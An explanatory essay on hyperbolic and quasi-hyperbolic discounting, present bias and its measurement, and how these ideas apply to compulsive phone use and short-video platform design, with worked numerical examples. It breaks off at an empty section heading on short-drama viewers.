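# Hyperbolic Discounting, Compulsive Technology Use and Commitment Devices

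## Why people pick a smaller reward now over a larger one later

Hyperbolic discounting is a theory of how people and other animals value delayed rewards. The value of a reward drops steeply over a short wait and only slowly over a longer one. As a result, a person can prefer a larger, later reward in advance but switch to a smaller one when it becomes available, even if they have learned nothing new. Psychologists built the theory on experiments with pigeons. Economists then used a simplified version to explain why people save less than they intend to. Researchers in both fields have since applied it to smoking, dieting, procrastination and spending more time on the phone than intended.

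A person might decide at noon to put their phone away and be asleep at eleven that night. By eleven they have learned nothing new about how they will feel at eight the next morning, but they open a social media app and scroll until half past twelve. At noon the next day they make the same plan. People often call such use compulsive, meaning only that the user would rather have avoided it, not that they have a diagnosed disorder.

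The choice is between a smaller, sooner reward (scrolling late at night) and a larger, later one (a rested morning). The person above chose sleep at noon but scrolling at eleven that night. Someone who simply liked scrolling more than sleep would have chosen scrolling at noon too. This switch is called a preference reversal, and the standard economic model of waiting does not allow for it.

### Exponential discounting

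The standard model comes from finance. At 10% interest a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 37 cents today. *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) explains that economists kept this arithmetic but replaced money with utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person, and the interest rate with a personal discount rate. A reward of size A at delay D then has the value V = A·e^(−kD), where k is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. Each additional hour of waiting reduces the remaining value by the same proportion.

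Suppose a person gives scrolling at 11 pm a value of 10 and being rested at 8 am, nine hours later, a value of 20. Under exponential discounting at a rate of k per hour, the ratio of the morning's value to scrolling's is 2·e^(−9k). This ratio is the same at noon, at seven and at eleven, because the time remaining until eleven cancels out. If k is 0.05, the rested morning is always worth about 1.28 times as much as scrolling. If k is 0.1, scrolling is worth more all day, by 3.3 to 2.7 at noon and by 10 to 8.1 at eleven, so the person already plans at noon to stay up. The two options are equally valuable when k is about 0.077. At any higher or lower rate, the person's plan matches the later choice.

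Schilbach (2020) explains in the MIT course *Psychology and Economics* that an exponential discounter applies the same discount rate at every horizon and so never reverses a preference. A commitment device removes or penalises an option that a person expects to be tempted by later. Exponential discounters have no use for one because they already know they won't be tempted.

### Hyperbolic discounting

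Hyperbolic discounting uses the same variables as exponential discounting but produces a different curve. Its formula is V = A/(1 + kD), which *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* (Zentall, 2021) credits to the psychologist James Mazur. The values below compare the two curves for the bedtime example, with k at 0.2 per hour for the hyperbolic curve and 0.05 for the exponential one.

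| Time of judging | Scrolling, hyperbolic | Rested morning, hyperbolic | Scrolling, exponential | Rested morning, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 7 pm | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| 11 pm | 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 12.8 |

At noon, scrolling is eleven hours away, so its value is 10/(1 + 2.2), or 3.1. The rested morning is twenty hours away and has a value of 20/(1 + 4), or 4.0, so the person prefers sleep. At 11 pm, scrolling is available immediately and worth its full 10, while the morning is still nine hours away and worth 20/2.8, or 7.1. The two values are equal at 7 pm, when both are 5.6.

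The two values cross because the nine-hour gap between the rewards matters less when both are further away. At eleven at night, the scrolling is immediate, while the nine-hour wait divides the morning's value by 2.8. At noon, the divisor is 3.2 for the scrolling and 5 for the morning, a ratio of about 1.6. The morning is worth twice as much as the scrolling before discounting, so it stays ahead until seven in the evening, when the ratio reaches two. Under this formula, the discount rate is 20% an hour for a reward about to arrive and 4% an hour for one twenty hours away.

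The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. A k of 0.2 per hour would halve the value of a payment due in five hours, and few people discount money that steeply. But the pattern also appears with real rewards. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes an experiment with very thirsty people in which 60% chose a drink of juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% chose the smaller amount. The extra wait was five minutes in both cases, so a steep discount rate alone cannot explain the difference. Comparing a near choice with a far one doesn't directly show people changing their minds, however, and researchers dispute how often tests of this kind reveal real inconsistency.

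Zentall points out that exponential discounting can also produce a preference reversal if the small and large rewards have different discount rates (k). But this explanation requires a second parameter and a reason for the difference, while hyperbolic discounting needs only one parameter.

### The β–δ model

Hyperbolas are awkward to use in models where a person makes many decisions in a row, so economists mostly use a substitute. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson took it from a model of how generations care for one another and named it "quasi-hyperbolic". The person gives full weight to what happens in the current period, such as today, a weight of βδ to the next period, βδ² to the one after, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, which is below 1, applies once to everything later than the current period and measures present bias.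 With the values Laibson used for illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the first four weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so nearly all of the drop comes between the current period and the next.

Suppose using the phone late at night brings pleasure worth 10 that night, and tiredness and unfinished work worth −15 the next day. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that all future effects are multiplied by 0.6, however far off they are. When the night comes, the user values the session at 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1 and scrolls. A day or more in advance, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the user values the same session at 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 and rejects it.

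In this example, with a pleasure of 10 and a β of 0.6, the user reverses their plan only if tomorrow's cost is between 10 and about 16.7. If the cost is below 10, the user plans to scroll and does so without regret. If it is above about 16.7, the user puts the phone down even when it is already in their hand. A person with a strong present bias can therefore still spend many evenings online exactly as they would have chosen in advance.

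People often confuse impatience, present bias and hyperbolic discounting. Impatience means giving the future little weight in general, and an extremely impatient person can still be perfectly consistent, like the exponential discounter who plans at noon to stay up. Newall and Peacey make the same distinction when they reserve the word "failings" for choices that a person later regrets. Present bias is the special weight a person gives to the present moment, represented by β. In hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows, between next week and the week after as well as between now and tomorrow.

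The last two models differ on how late a user can act to prevent the scrolling. In the hyperbolic example, the user comes to prefer scrolling at seven, four hours before the session starts, so they would need to act before then. In the β–δ model with δ at 1, the plan holds until the session counts as "now", so a user could still want to block the app at five to eleven. The economist decides whether "now" lasts a minute or an evening when choosing the length of a period, because the formula doesn't specify it.

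Newall and Peacey reject the assumption, behind both curves, that people can picture future outcomes without effort. In their model, people discount rationally, but only as far ahead as they have mentally simulated. Preferences reverse because the near future takes more attention to simulate than an equal stretch of time further off. The remedy would then be to think further ahead, whereas the hyperbolic account suggests binding oneself.

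### Naive and sophisticated users

People with present bias may or may not know they have it, a distinction that *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) made central. A naive person believes their future self will be as patient as they now plan to be, while a sophisticated person knows exactly how biased they will be. The usual notation gives each person a true β and a β they believe they will have. The believed β is 1 for the naive person and equals the true β for the sophisticated person.

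Most people are probably only partly aware of their present bias. Schilbach's lecture *Time Preferences (Applications) I* gives the example of someone whose true β is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.8. For the late session, with its pleasure of 10 and later harm of 15, this person forecasts 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2 and expects to put the phone down. At eleven, the actual value is 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, so they scroll. A sophisticated user with the same true β would have forecast the +1. With these payoffs, the person predicts their behavior correctly only if they believe their β is below two thirds.

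There is some evidence that people see present bias more readily in others than in themselves. In an online experiment by Fedyk, reported in Laibson's 2018 lecture, participants working at a tedious task showed an average β of 0.82. They estimated other people's β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, which means they believed they had no present bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that knowing about one's own present bias can lead to a worse choice. In their example, a person has a coupon for one film over four Saturdays, the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order, and β is one half. A person without present bias waits for the last and best film. A naive person skips the first two, confident of holding out, but on the third Saturday compares 8 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and goes. A sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare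 5 now with half of 8, which is 4, and go. Because they also foresee that, on the first Saturday they compare 3 now with half of 5, which is 2.5, and use the coupon on the worst film.

The result changes when the task is a chore. Suppose the person must give up one of the four films to write a report. The naive person puts it off every week and misses the best film. The sophisticated person foresees this delay and writes the report on the second Saturday.

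Scrolling is a treat, so the coupon story is the closer match. A person who expects to be on the phone by midnight anyway may decide to start now. The match is loose, though, because the coupon buys only one film and giving in early uses it up, while a person who scrolls tonight can scroll again tomorrow. The coupon story still supports a more modest point, that knowing about a future lapse does not prevent it unless the person can also change what their later self is able to do.

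### From Strotz to O'Donoghue and Rabin

Economists described this preference long before there were formulas for it. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that a perfect mind would give future pleasures and pains the same weight as present ones, after allowing for uncertainty, but that no human mind does. Twenty years later Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk came close to describing the β–δ model when he noted that there may be a large difference between an enjoyment available now and one that is not, but hardly any between one that is far away and one that is farther.

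In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), Strotz assumed that the weight a person gives a future date depends on how far away it is. A plan made in 1956 for dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 will then survive into 1957 only if the two years keep the same relative importance as they get closer. Strotz proved that this holds for every plan only when the discount rate is constant, as in exponential discounting, which he called the case of harmony. People with any other pattern of discounting face what he called an "intertemporal tussle" and can respond in one of three ways. They can fail to notice the problem and become spendthrifts, bind themselves in advance, or give up on the ideal plan and pick the best one they will actually carry out.

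Strotz suspected that most people are born with a bowed discount curve and that parents and social pressure train them to act as though it were straight. He had no experiments and offered this as a supposition, citing everyday remarks about quitting after the weekend and speculating about poorer households in a way that reads badly now.

Ainslie recounts that pigeons in the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's laboratory pecked at two keys in proportion to how often each one yielded grain. When Herrnstein and Shin-Ho Chung delayed the grain, the birds pecked in inverse proportion to the delay. If value is inversely proportional to delay, its curve is a hyperbola, but an immediate reward would have infinite value. Mazur's formula avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator.

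George Ainslie then looked for the reversal itself. His *Annotated Bibliography* describes a 1974 experiment in which a minority of pigeons robustly learned to peck a key whose only effect was to keep them from choosing an immediate but inferior reward a little later. He and Herrnstein showed the reversal directly in 1981. Their pigeons chose between shorter and longer access to grain, with the longer access always starting four seconds later. As the experimenters added up to twelve seconds to the wait for both, every bird switched from the shorter access to the longer. Ainslie's 1983 study with Varda Haendel found the same temporary preference for the smaller, earlier reward in people choosing between sums of money, whether or not they had a substance abuse disorder and whether or not the money was real.

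A pigeon's twelve-second delay is very different from a person's evening on the phone, but the birds' behavior shows that preferences can reverse without advertising, guilt or broken resolutions, since pigeons have none of these. The 1975 paper drew implications for people, including that someone with a bowed discount curve relates to their future selves somewhat as they do to other people, and has to bargain with them or limit their choices.

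Laibson brought hyperbolic discounting into mainstream economics in 1997, with a model of people who keep their savings in houses and pensions partly because they cannot spend them on impulse. He treated a person as a series of selves playing a game, each in control for one period. He chose the β–δ form because it has the main property of the hyperbola and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential. Any estimate of a person's β therefore assumes this convenient approximation. O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced the term "present-biased preferences" as a plainer description of the underlying trait. They illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off if asked on the morning of April 1.

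### The argument about phones

The argument from this theory to the view that people should have tools to limit their own phone use has five premises.

1. People's preferences reverse in the way described: they favour the larger-later reward in advance and the smaller-sooner one when it is at hand.
2. Social media platforms and similar services offer their rewards at once, while most of the costs come later.
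3. Reversals of this kind explain a good part of the use that people would rather have avoided.
4. The earlier preference deserves weight when it conflicts with the later one.
5. Commitment devices and related tools can serve the earlier preference at an acceptable cost.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. People may reverse their preferences over juice and money but scroll late for some other reason, such as habit or because they are already sleeping badly that night. The theory would then be true but have little to do with phones. The third premise is also a claim about quantity, so an experiment that only detects some present bias among users does not establish it.

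Measurement will not establish the fourth. In the β–δ example, the session is worth +1 to the user at eleven but −3 the day before, and the formula does not determine which value should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour a long-run view, in which an imaginary earlier self weighs all later periods equally, making the session worth −5. But Zentall observes that a person who gives in is choosing what has the greater value to them at that time. Strotz thought the ethical question "basically unanswered if not unanswerable", although he was willing to trust a person's plans for their own future if they did not begin too soon.

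The fifth premise depends partly on who the users are. A fully naive user sees no need for a blocker and will not install one, no matter how much it would help. A partly naive user may choose one too weak to stop them, and so put up with the restriction and still stay up late. Strotz also asked why people do not bind themselves far more often, and answered that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will come up. Nothing unexpected happened in the afternoon of the bedtime example, but a lock set at noon would also hold on an evening when a friend in trouble was trying to get through.

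## Whether discounting tests show inconsistent preferences, and whether heavy phone users differ

The first premise of the argument about phones is that people's preferences reverse. Most discounting tests instead measure how much people dislike waiting, so it matters which test a study used.

### How researchers measure present bias

The usual test in research on phones is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a list of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. One item offers €15 today or €35 in 13 days. Someone who discounts hyperbolically is indifferent between them when 15 = 35/(1 + 13k), which gives a discount rate k of about 0.10 per day. Anyone who takes the €15 has a higher k, and their other answers narrow the estimate.

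But an exponential discounter with a rate above about 6.5% a day also takes the €15. A researcher has to add the same delay to both payments to tell the two apart. Suppose one person discounts hyperbolically with a k of 0.15 and another discounts exponentially at 7% a day. Both take €15 today over €35 in 13 days. If the choice is between €15 in 30 days and €35 in 43 days, the hyperbolic discounter waits for the €35 and the exponential discounter still takes the €15. The questionnaire cannot show this difference because its smaller payment is always due today.

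Even in the longer version, people answer both questions in one sitting, so they have no chance to change their minds. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked people to choose once and then again weeks later. Many of those who changed their minds had shown no present bias in the first sitting. Presumably their tastes or circumstances had shifted for some other reason.

Tests that use money have a further problem because people do not have to spend the money when they receive it. Someone who takes €50 today can spend it later, and someone who waits for €60 can still buy lunch today with money they already have. Their choice may depend on whether they trust the experimenter to pay, or on what it costs them to borrow, and hardly at all on how they weigh pleasure now against pleasure later. Reddinger (2025) points out in *Temptation* that only someone extremely short of cash would need a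 few dollars from an experiment to consume more that day.

Tests that use work avoid this problem, because nobody can store up an hour of typing or pass it on to someone else. Some researchers therefore ask people to schedule tedious tasks a few days ahead and then ask them again on the day. Someone with present bias agrees on Monday to do a fair share of the work on Wednesday, but wants to do less when Wednesday comes.

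With this design too, researchers can mistake a change in circumstances for inconsistent preferences, since a worker who cuts Wednesday's tasks may have slept badly on Tuesday. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, discuss a version of this objection by Strack and Taubinsky. If a study records only which option people preferred before and after, their answers fit different assumptions about what they learned in between. Researchers can avoid this problem by also measuring how strongly people prefer an option, for example by varying the pay.

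### Estimates for money, work and consumption

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies of the β–δ model. For money, the average β was 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (the tendency to publish results that show an effect). For other rewards, it was 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

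People seem to be present-biased, on average, about things they experience directly, but the bias is milder than in the earlier example, which used a β of 0.6. In that example, a late-night session brought pleasure worth 10 and harm worth 15 the next day. At a β of 0.75, the user values the session at 10 − 11.25, or −1.25, and puts the phone down. This user reverses their plan only if the later harm is between 10 and 13.3, compared with 10 to 16.7 at a β of 0.6. At the average β for money, the range is only 10 to 10.7. In this model, a person with average present bias gives in when the choice is close and resists the sessions they would regret most, though a series of close choices can still fill an evening.

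Estimates vary a lot between studies. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all asked people to divide money or work between two dates. They also found present bias on average. The type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, but its effect weakened once they corrected for selective reporting.

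Present bias over money can be strong. In an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food, and students who were more biased about one tended to be more biased about the other. Students with little money may spend whatever they receive straight away, so choosing when to be paid would be much more like choosing when to eat.

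Cerrone's team estimated bias over work and bias over money in the same people. On three consecutive days, online participants chose how many transcription jobs to do that day and on later days, at rates from 1p to 9p a job. All the pay arrived on the third day. To measure bias over work, the team compared choices about jobs due that day with choices about jobs due later. They measured bias over money by comparing choices made on the third day, when the pay was immediate, with earlier ones.

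Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, which gave a β for work of 0.70 to 0.79. The β for money was between 0.93 and 1.09, statistically indistinguishable from 1. Individuals varied a lot around this average, with about half the participants present-biased over money and the other half future-biased.

Cerrone and colleagues also had people predict their own later choices. The predictions imply a believed β for work of 0.80 to 0.88, so participants seem to have foreseen part of their bias, unlike those in Fedyk's experiment, who on average foresaw none of their own bias. But the evidence is weak, because the gap between actual and believed β was not statistically significant and the analysis included only 80 of the original 138 participants. The researchers excluded people who dropped out, never varied their answers or often departed from basic patterns,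 such as being willing to work more for higher pay. People may also find it easier to predict their choices one day ahead than a week ahead, as Fedyk's participants had to.

Reddinger's experiment suggests that the usual methods may miss most of the bias. Online workers divided 360 rows of tedious counting between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, at five exchange rates between work now and work later. In the standard version, each of the ten choices had a one in ten chance of being carried out, and β was 0.895. It was 0.281 in another version, where workers knew which exchange rate would apply and learned before choosing on Wednesday that this choice would be carried out.

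If that figure is right, laboratory estimates badly understate the pull of an app that opens as soon as someone taps it. But the standard error is 0.19, so values up to about 0.65 are also plausible. Reddinger also had to take the other parameters in the calculation from the standard group, because workers in the certain version made only one choice that mattered each day. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that β is near 0.9, but it is only weak evidence for a value near 0.3.

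### Other explanations of the hyperbolic curve

Several researchers accept that people's choices often fit a hyperbolic curve but doubt that this is because people give special weight to the present. Their explanations differ on whether people really reverse their plans and whether anyone would want a commitment device.

#### Uncertainty about the reward

Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, considered the risk that a delayed reward never arrives. If the risk per hour is constant and known, the chance of getting the reward falls exponentially with the delay, D. If the person doesn't know the risk, and their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall chance of getting the reward is 1/(1 + kD), the same as the hyperbolic formula.

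A person of this kind can infer from an uneventful wait that the risk is probably low. In the bedtime example, with k at 0.2, the chance at noon that nothing goes wrong before eleven at night is 1/3.2, and the chance that nothing goes wrong before the next morning is 1/5. If all is well at eleven, the chance of reaching the morning is 3.2/5, or 0.64. The rested morning is then worth 12.8 and scrolling is worth 10, so the person goes to bed as planned. They would look inconsistent on a questionnaire about near and far rewards but would never need a blocker.

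This account does not easily explain the results of the experiments on work. The people who cut back on their planned work when the day came had learned nothing new about whether next week would come.

Another argument about uncertainty does allow for preference reversals. Halevy, whose 2008 paper Reddinger builds on, treats only the present as certain and everything in the future as slightly risky. Many people give certainty extra weight, so a reward becomes more appealing when it is available immediately. Reddinger cites a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82% of people preferred a hypothetical $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When every payment had only a 50% chance of being made, the figures were 39% and 33%, so making the $50 immediate had little effect on people's choices.

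Reddinger's own results support this only in part. If certainty itself attracted people, β should fall sharply when a choice goes from a one in two chance of counting to a certainty. The estimates were 0.336 and 0.281, too close to tell apart. β fell more when workers knew which exchange rate would apply, which also made their decision simpler.

#### How people divide up time

*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) argues that people discount more in total when they consider a period in pieces than when they consider it whole. A study that compares today with next month, and then today with next year, will find a higher monthly rate over the single month. This could be because people are especially impatient about the near future, as researchers usually conclude, or simply because a month is shorter than a year. In three experiments that separated these explanations,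 Read found strong effects of dividing up the period and no evidence that impatience declined for periods further in the future.

This is a serious problem for studies that start every interval today. It matters less when the interval stays the same length. The gap between rewards was always five minutes in the juice experiment and four seconds in the pigeon experiment, yet preferences still shifted as both rewards moved further away. In the bedtime example, the gap between scrolling and the morning is nine hours whenever the person thinks about it, so Read's effect would not produce a reversal or a wish to lock the phone.

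#### Similarity

Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology?*, complained that economists had swapped one formula for another without looking at how people decide. He suggested that people compare options feature by feature and ignore any feature on which the options look alike. A person may then take a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow, because today and tomorrow look different, but choose the larger reward when the delays are 30 and 31 days, which look much the same. He supported this with survey questions whose answers conflicted with both hyperbolic and exponential discounting.

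This account fits the juice results as well as a hyperbola does, since 20 and 25 minutes look more alike than zero and five. It has more difficulty explaining why present bias is usually stronger for food than for cash, because the dates look equally similar in both cases. The account does predict that people really change their minds as a date approaches, but it leaves open whether they foresee this, so it makes no clear prediction about commitment.

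#### Difficulty in judging delayed rewards

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who are perfectly patient but have only a noisy estimate of how good a future event will be. Because they know the estimate is noisy, they adjust it towards the usual value of such events, and they adjust it more for more distant events. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, their choices follow 1/(1 + αD), where α plays the role of k. Their preferences reverse as events come closer, but they don't want to bind themselves, because they lack foresight rather than self-control and expect to judge their options better later.

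In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) found that people whose choices were more hyperbolic also tended to be less consistent and less sure of their answers. Making the choices more complicated strengthened the pattern. Nearly the same curve appeared in problems that needed similar arithmetic but involved no delay. They conclude that even people with exponential preferences would produce hyperbolic answers by mistake.

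This evidence undermines hyperbolic discount curves estimated from money choices, but it applies less easily to a user who has opened the same app on hundreds of evenings. Experience should help them predict how they will feel the next morning, which on this view should also reduce their discounting. If they keep breaking the same plan, difficulty in judging the outcome becomes a less convincing explanation.

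| Explanation | Do plans reverse over time? | Is there a reason to want commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β below 1) | Yes | Yes, if the person foresees the reversal |
| Unknown risk (Sozou) | No | No |
| Extra weight on certainty (Halevy) | Yes | Yes, if the person foresees the reversal |
| Divided intervals (Read) | No | No |
| Similarity (Rubinstein) | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Noisy foresight (Gabaix and Laibson) | Yes | No |
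| Mistakes in complex choices (Enke and colleagues) | Not necessarily | No |

The explanations are compatible, and answers to money questionnaires probably reflect several of them at once. A hyperbolic curve fitted to those answers is therefore little reason alone to expect that a person would want or benefit from a blocker. The experiments on work give a better reason to expect this.

### Discounting among heavy phone users

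Research on phone users has relied mostly on money questionnaires. In *Likes and impulsivity*, one of the more carefully measured studies, Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020) invited iPhone users to a laboratory in Berlin without telling them in advance what the study was about. At the end of each session they photographed the phone's battery screen, which shows how long the owner has used each app over the past seven to ten days. The 101 people with usable records spent an average of 3 hours and 12 minutes a day on their phones.

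People with more screen time chose the larger, later sum less often (r = −0.25), a correlation that accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. This measure of screen time excludes music, television, calls and navigation. When these are included, the correlation shrinks to −0.17 and is no longer statistically significant. Time on social media and time on games each predicted steeper discounting, while messaging, shopping and browsing did not.

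In *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* (2022), the same two researchers, Schulz van Endert and Mohr, asked 214 Instagram users to make hypothetical choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later, for money, followers and likes. People who were impatient about one tended to be impatient about the others, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.60. But none of the three kinds of impatience was related to how long people said they spent on Instagram. Users who typically got more likes appeared to discount likes more steeply, but the regression that produced this result explained no more overall than chance would.

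People are bad at estimating their own use, which may explain part of the null result. In the Berlin study, only 12% chose the right range for their screen time. Poor estimates are probably not the whole explanation, because even self-reported use was related to discounting in that study (r = −0.23).

*Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) combined 78 studies. Some compared people with and without a problem, and the paper reports the difference between these groups as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. Others correlated discounting with a score for the problem's severity.

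| Problem | Difference between groups (d) | Correlation with severity (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Internet gaming disorder | 0.89 | too few studies |
| Internet or smartphone use | 0.16, not significant | 0.13 |

The gaming figure depends heavily on a single study. Weinsztok and colleagues recalculated it without that study but give the result as 0.53, 0.59 and 0.68 in different parts of the paper. For internet and smartphone use, a correction for missing studies reduced the correlation from 0.13 to 0.08. At that size, discounting accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how severe people's problems are. Weinsztok and colleagues suggest that questionnaires on smartphone problems may be less accurate than those on gambling. Heavy phone use may also be so common that we can infer little about a person from it.

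Later studies are small and their results are mixed. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Frequency of Social Media Use Is Associated with Delay Discounting*, Walton, Moss and colleagues report that among 120 adults aged 55 and over, those who said they used social media more often discounted money slightly more steeply (β = 0.17, where β is a standardised regression coefficient, not the present-bias parameter). Among the 79 people in *Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use*, excessive users discounted more steeply than the rest, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

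*Social media sites users' choice between utilitarian and informational reinforcers* (Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrío and colleagues, 2023) offered 311 young people in Bogotá hypothetical choices between money and 5, 15 or 45 minutes of social media. Participants wanted slightly more money when it would come a week later, but their choices had no significant correlation with their scores on a social media addiction scale. The test had little chance of detecting a correlation because the lowest payment on offer was 10,000 pesos (about $2.50), and the average participant switched to money at or just above that amount, even when the alternative was 45 minutes online.

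### Why a correlation with steep discounting is weak evidence

Even a strong correlation between discounting and phone use would not show that phone users break their own plans. Both studies by Schulz van Endert and Mohr used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which cannot separate present bias from plain impatience. Time spent on the phone doesn't identify a self-control problem either, since a person who spends four hours a day on their phone as planned has none in the sense used here. Someone who plans on twenty minutes and spends forty does have one, but would count as a light user in all of these studies.

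For the same reason, the weak correlations are not strong evidence against present bias. The theory predicts that people will use their phones more than they planned, and none of these studies measured that. Total time is a poor measure even of the problems that users report. Klein, Brand and Wegmann, in *Seeking pleasure or seeking compensation*, conclude that time on social networks and the severity of problematic use are not necessarily associated with the same traits.

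Tests that offer only money may also miss impatience for the activity itself. All but one of the studies in Weinsztok's review used only money. The exception, by Buono and colleagues, found that video game players discounted game time more steeply than money, whether they played a lot or a little.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Impatient people may pick up their phones more often, or years of quick rewards from phones may make people impatient. Something else, such as stress or lack of sleep, could cause both. Schulz van Endert and Mohr lean towards the first explanation because of a field experiment in which Hadar and colleagues gave smartphones to people who had never owned one. After three months the new owners' discounting had not changed, although heavy users in the same project discounted more steeply than non-users. Three months is too short to rule out a slower effect,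 particularly in children.

Studies that follow people for years could help settle the matter, and smoking research already has one. *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* uses tests of young people in four European countries at ages 14, 16, 18 and 22 to examine whether steep discounting comes before smoking or follows it. Phone research appears to have no equivalent, even among the studies from 2025 and 2026.

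## How platform design turns a short impulse into hours of use

The β–δ model does not specify how long the present lasts. Renjie Bao (2025) argues in *Just One More Clip* that even a present of a few minutes can lead to a whole evening of use, because people decide about short videos one at a time and the app's pull starts again with each decision.

### A temptation that restarts with every clip

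In Bao's model, each minute of video has a true value x, measured against whatever else the user could be doing. If x is below zero, the user would be better off closing the app. The user also feels a temptation worth κ (kappa) a minute, but only for the next χ (chi) minutes of video, and values later minutes at x. At every clip the user decides again whether to watch, without realising that at later clips the next χ minutes will be just as tempting.

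In this example, a user has x = −1, κ = 3 and χ = 2, and each clip lasts a minute. The table shows what each clip seems to be worth to the user at each decision.

| Time of deciding | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At clip 1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| At clip 2 | seen | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| At clip 3 | seen | seen | +2 | +2 | −1 |

At the first clip, the user plans to watch two clips and stop. By the second, the third clip is close enough to be tempting, so the user again plans to watch two and stop. The same thing happens at every clip. After an hour, the user has lost 60 units of value without ever planning to watch for more than two minutes.

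Anyone with an x between −3 and 0 behaves the same way. A user with x = −4 finds even the next clip unattractive and closes the app, and a user with a positive x is right to keep watching. With one-minute clips, the duration of the temptation, χ, affects only the plan. A user whose temptation lasts ten minutes plans to watch ten clips instead of two, but both users watch for as long as there are clips.

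Bao shows that the β–δ model produces the same behavior if the present lasts χ minutes. Suppose an hour of scrolling brings pleasure worth 10 tonight and harm worth 12 tomorrow, and β is 0.75, the average that Cheung, Tymula and Wang found for rewards other than money. If the user decides minute by minute, each minute's pleasure counts in full and its harm counts for three quarters. The total over the hour is 10 − 9 = +1, so they scroll. If they had to commit to the whole hour at the start, and the present lasted five minutes, only the first five minutes of pleasure would count in full, and the rest would count for three quarters. The pleasure would then be worth about 7.7 and the harm still 9, so they would go to bed.

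A sophisticated user, knowing that one clip leads to sixty, would weigh the 6 units of temptation in the next two minutes against the 60 units they stand to lose over the hour, and would never open the app. Foresight led to a worse choice in O'Donoghue and Rabin's coupon example, but here it solves the problem, at least for someone with no other reason to open the app. Bao assumes that everyone in the data is naive, because it is impossible to tell from the purchases how much people foresee.

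### Clip length, infinite scroll and autoplay

Now suppose each clip lasts n minutes and the user has to watch it to the end. Its true value is nx. The temptation covers the whole clip if the clip is shorter than χ, and otherwise only the first χ minutes. The user watches whenever

nx + min(n, χ)κ > 0,

where min(n, χ) is the smaller of the two numbers. For the user above, a one-minute clip seems to be worth −1 + 3 = +2. A twelve-minute clip seems to be worth −12 + 2 × 3 = −6, so they don't start it. This user accepts any clip shorter than six minutes.

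Longer clips protect the people who dislike the videos most. Someone with x = −0.4 values a twelve-minute clip at −4.8 + 6 = +1.2 and still watches one after another, though they lose less per minute than the people whom longer clips protect. Bao compares longer clips to the American ban on selling single cigarettes, which makes 20 the minimum pack size. A smoker who would buy one more cigarette may think harder about buying 20.

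The result depends on the user having to finish the clip. YouTube viewers can leave at any moment, so they are still deciding minute by minute, however long the video is. In the model, the effect comes from how much the user has to commit to at once. A long video therefore helps only if people treat it as a single choice, as they might when deciding late at night whether to start a two-hour film.

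Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user moves down the page. This keeps each commitment small and leaves no pauses between decisions. Bao shows why pauses matter by adding a break with nothing tempting in it. At the start of a two-minute break, the next clip is too far away to tempt a user with χ = 2, who sees its true value of −1 and leaves. A user with χ = 3 is still tempted by the clip and waits for it.

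Autoplay starts the next video, so the user has to act to stop. Stopping becomes a small chore, and naive people with present bias put chores off. Bao's data do not test autoplay or infinite scroll. *Can't Stop* (2026) studied gradual interventions against infinite scroll and found that their effect depended on the type of intervention and on users' self-regulation, but hardly on context.

### What viewers of a short drama bought and watched

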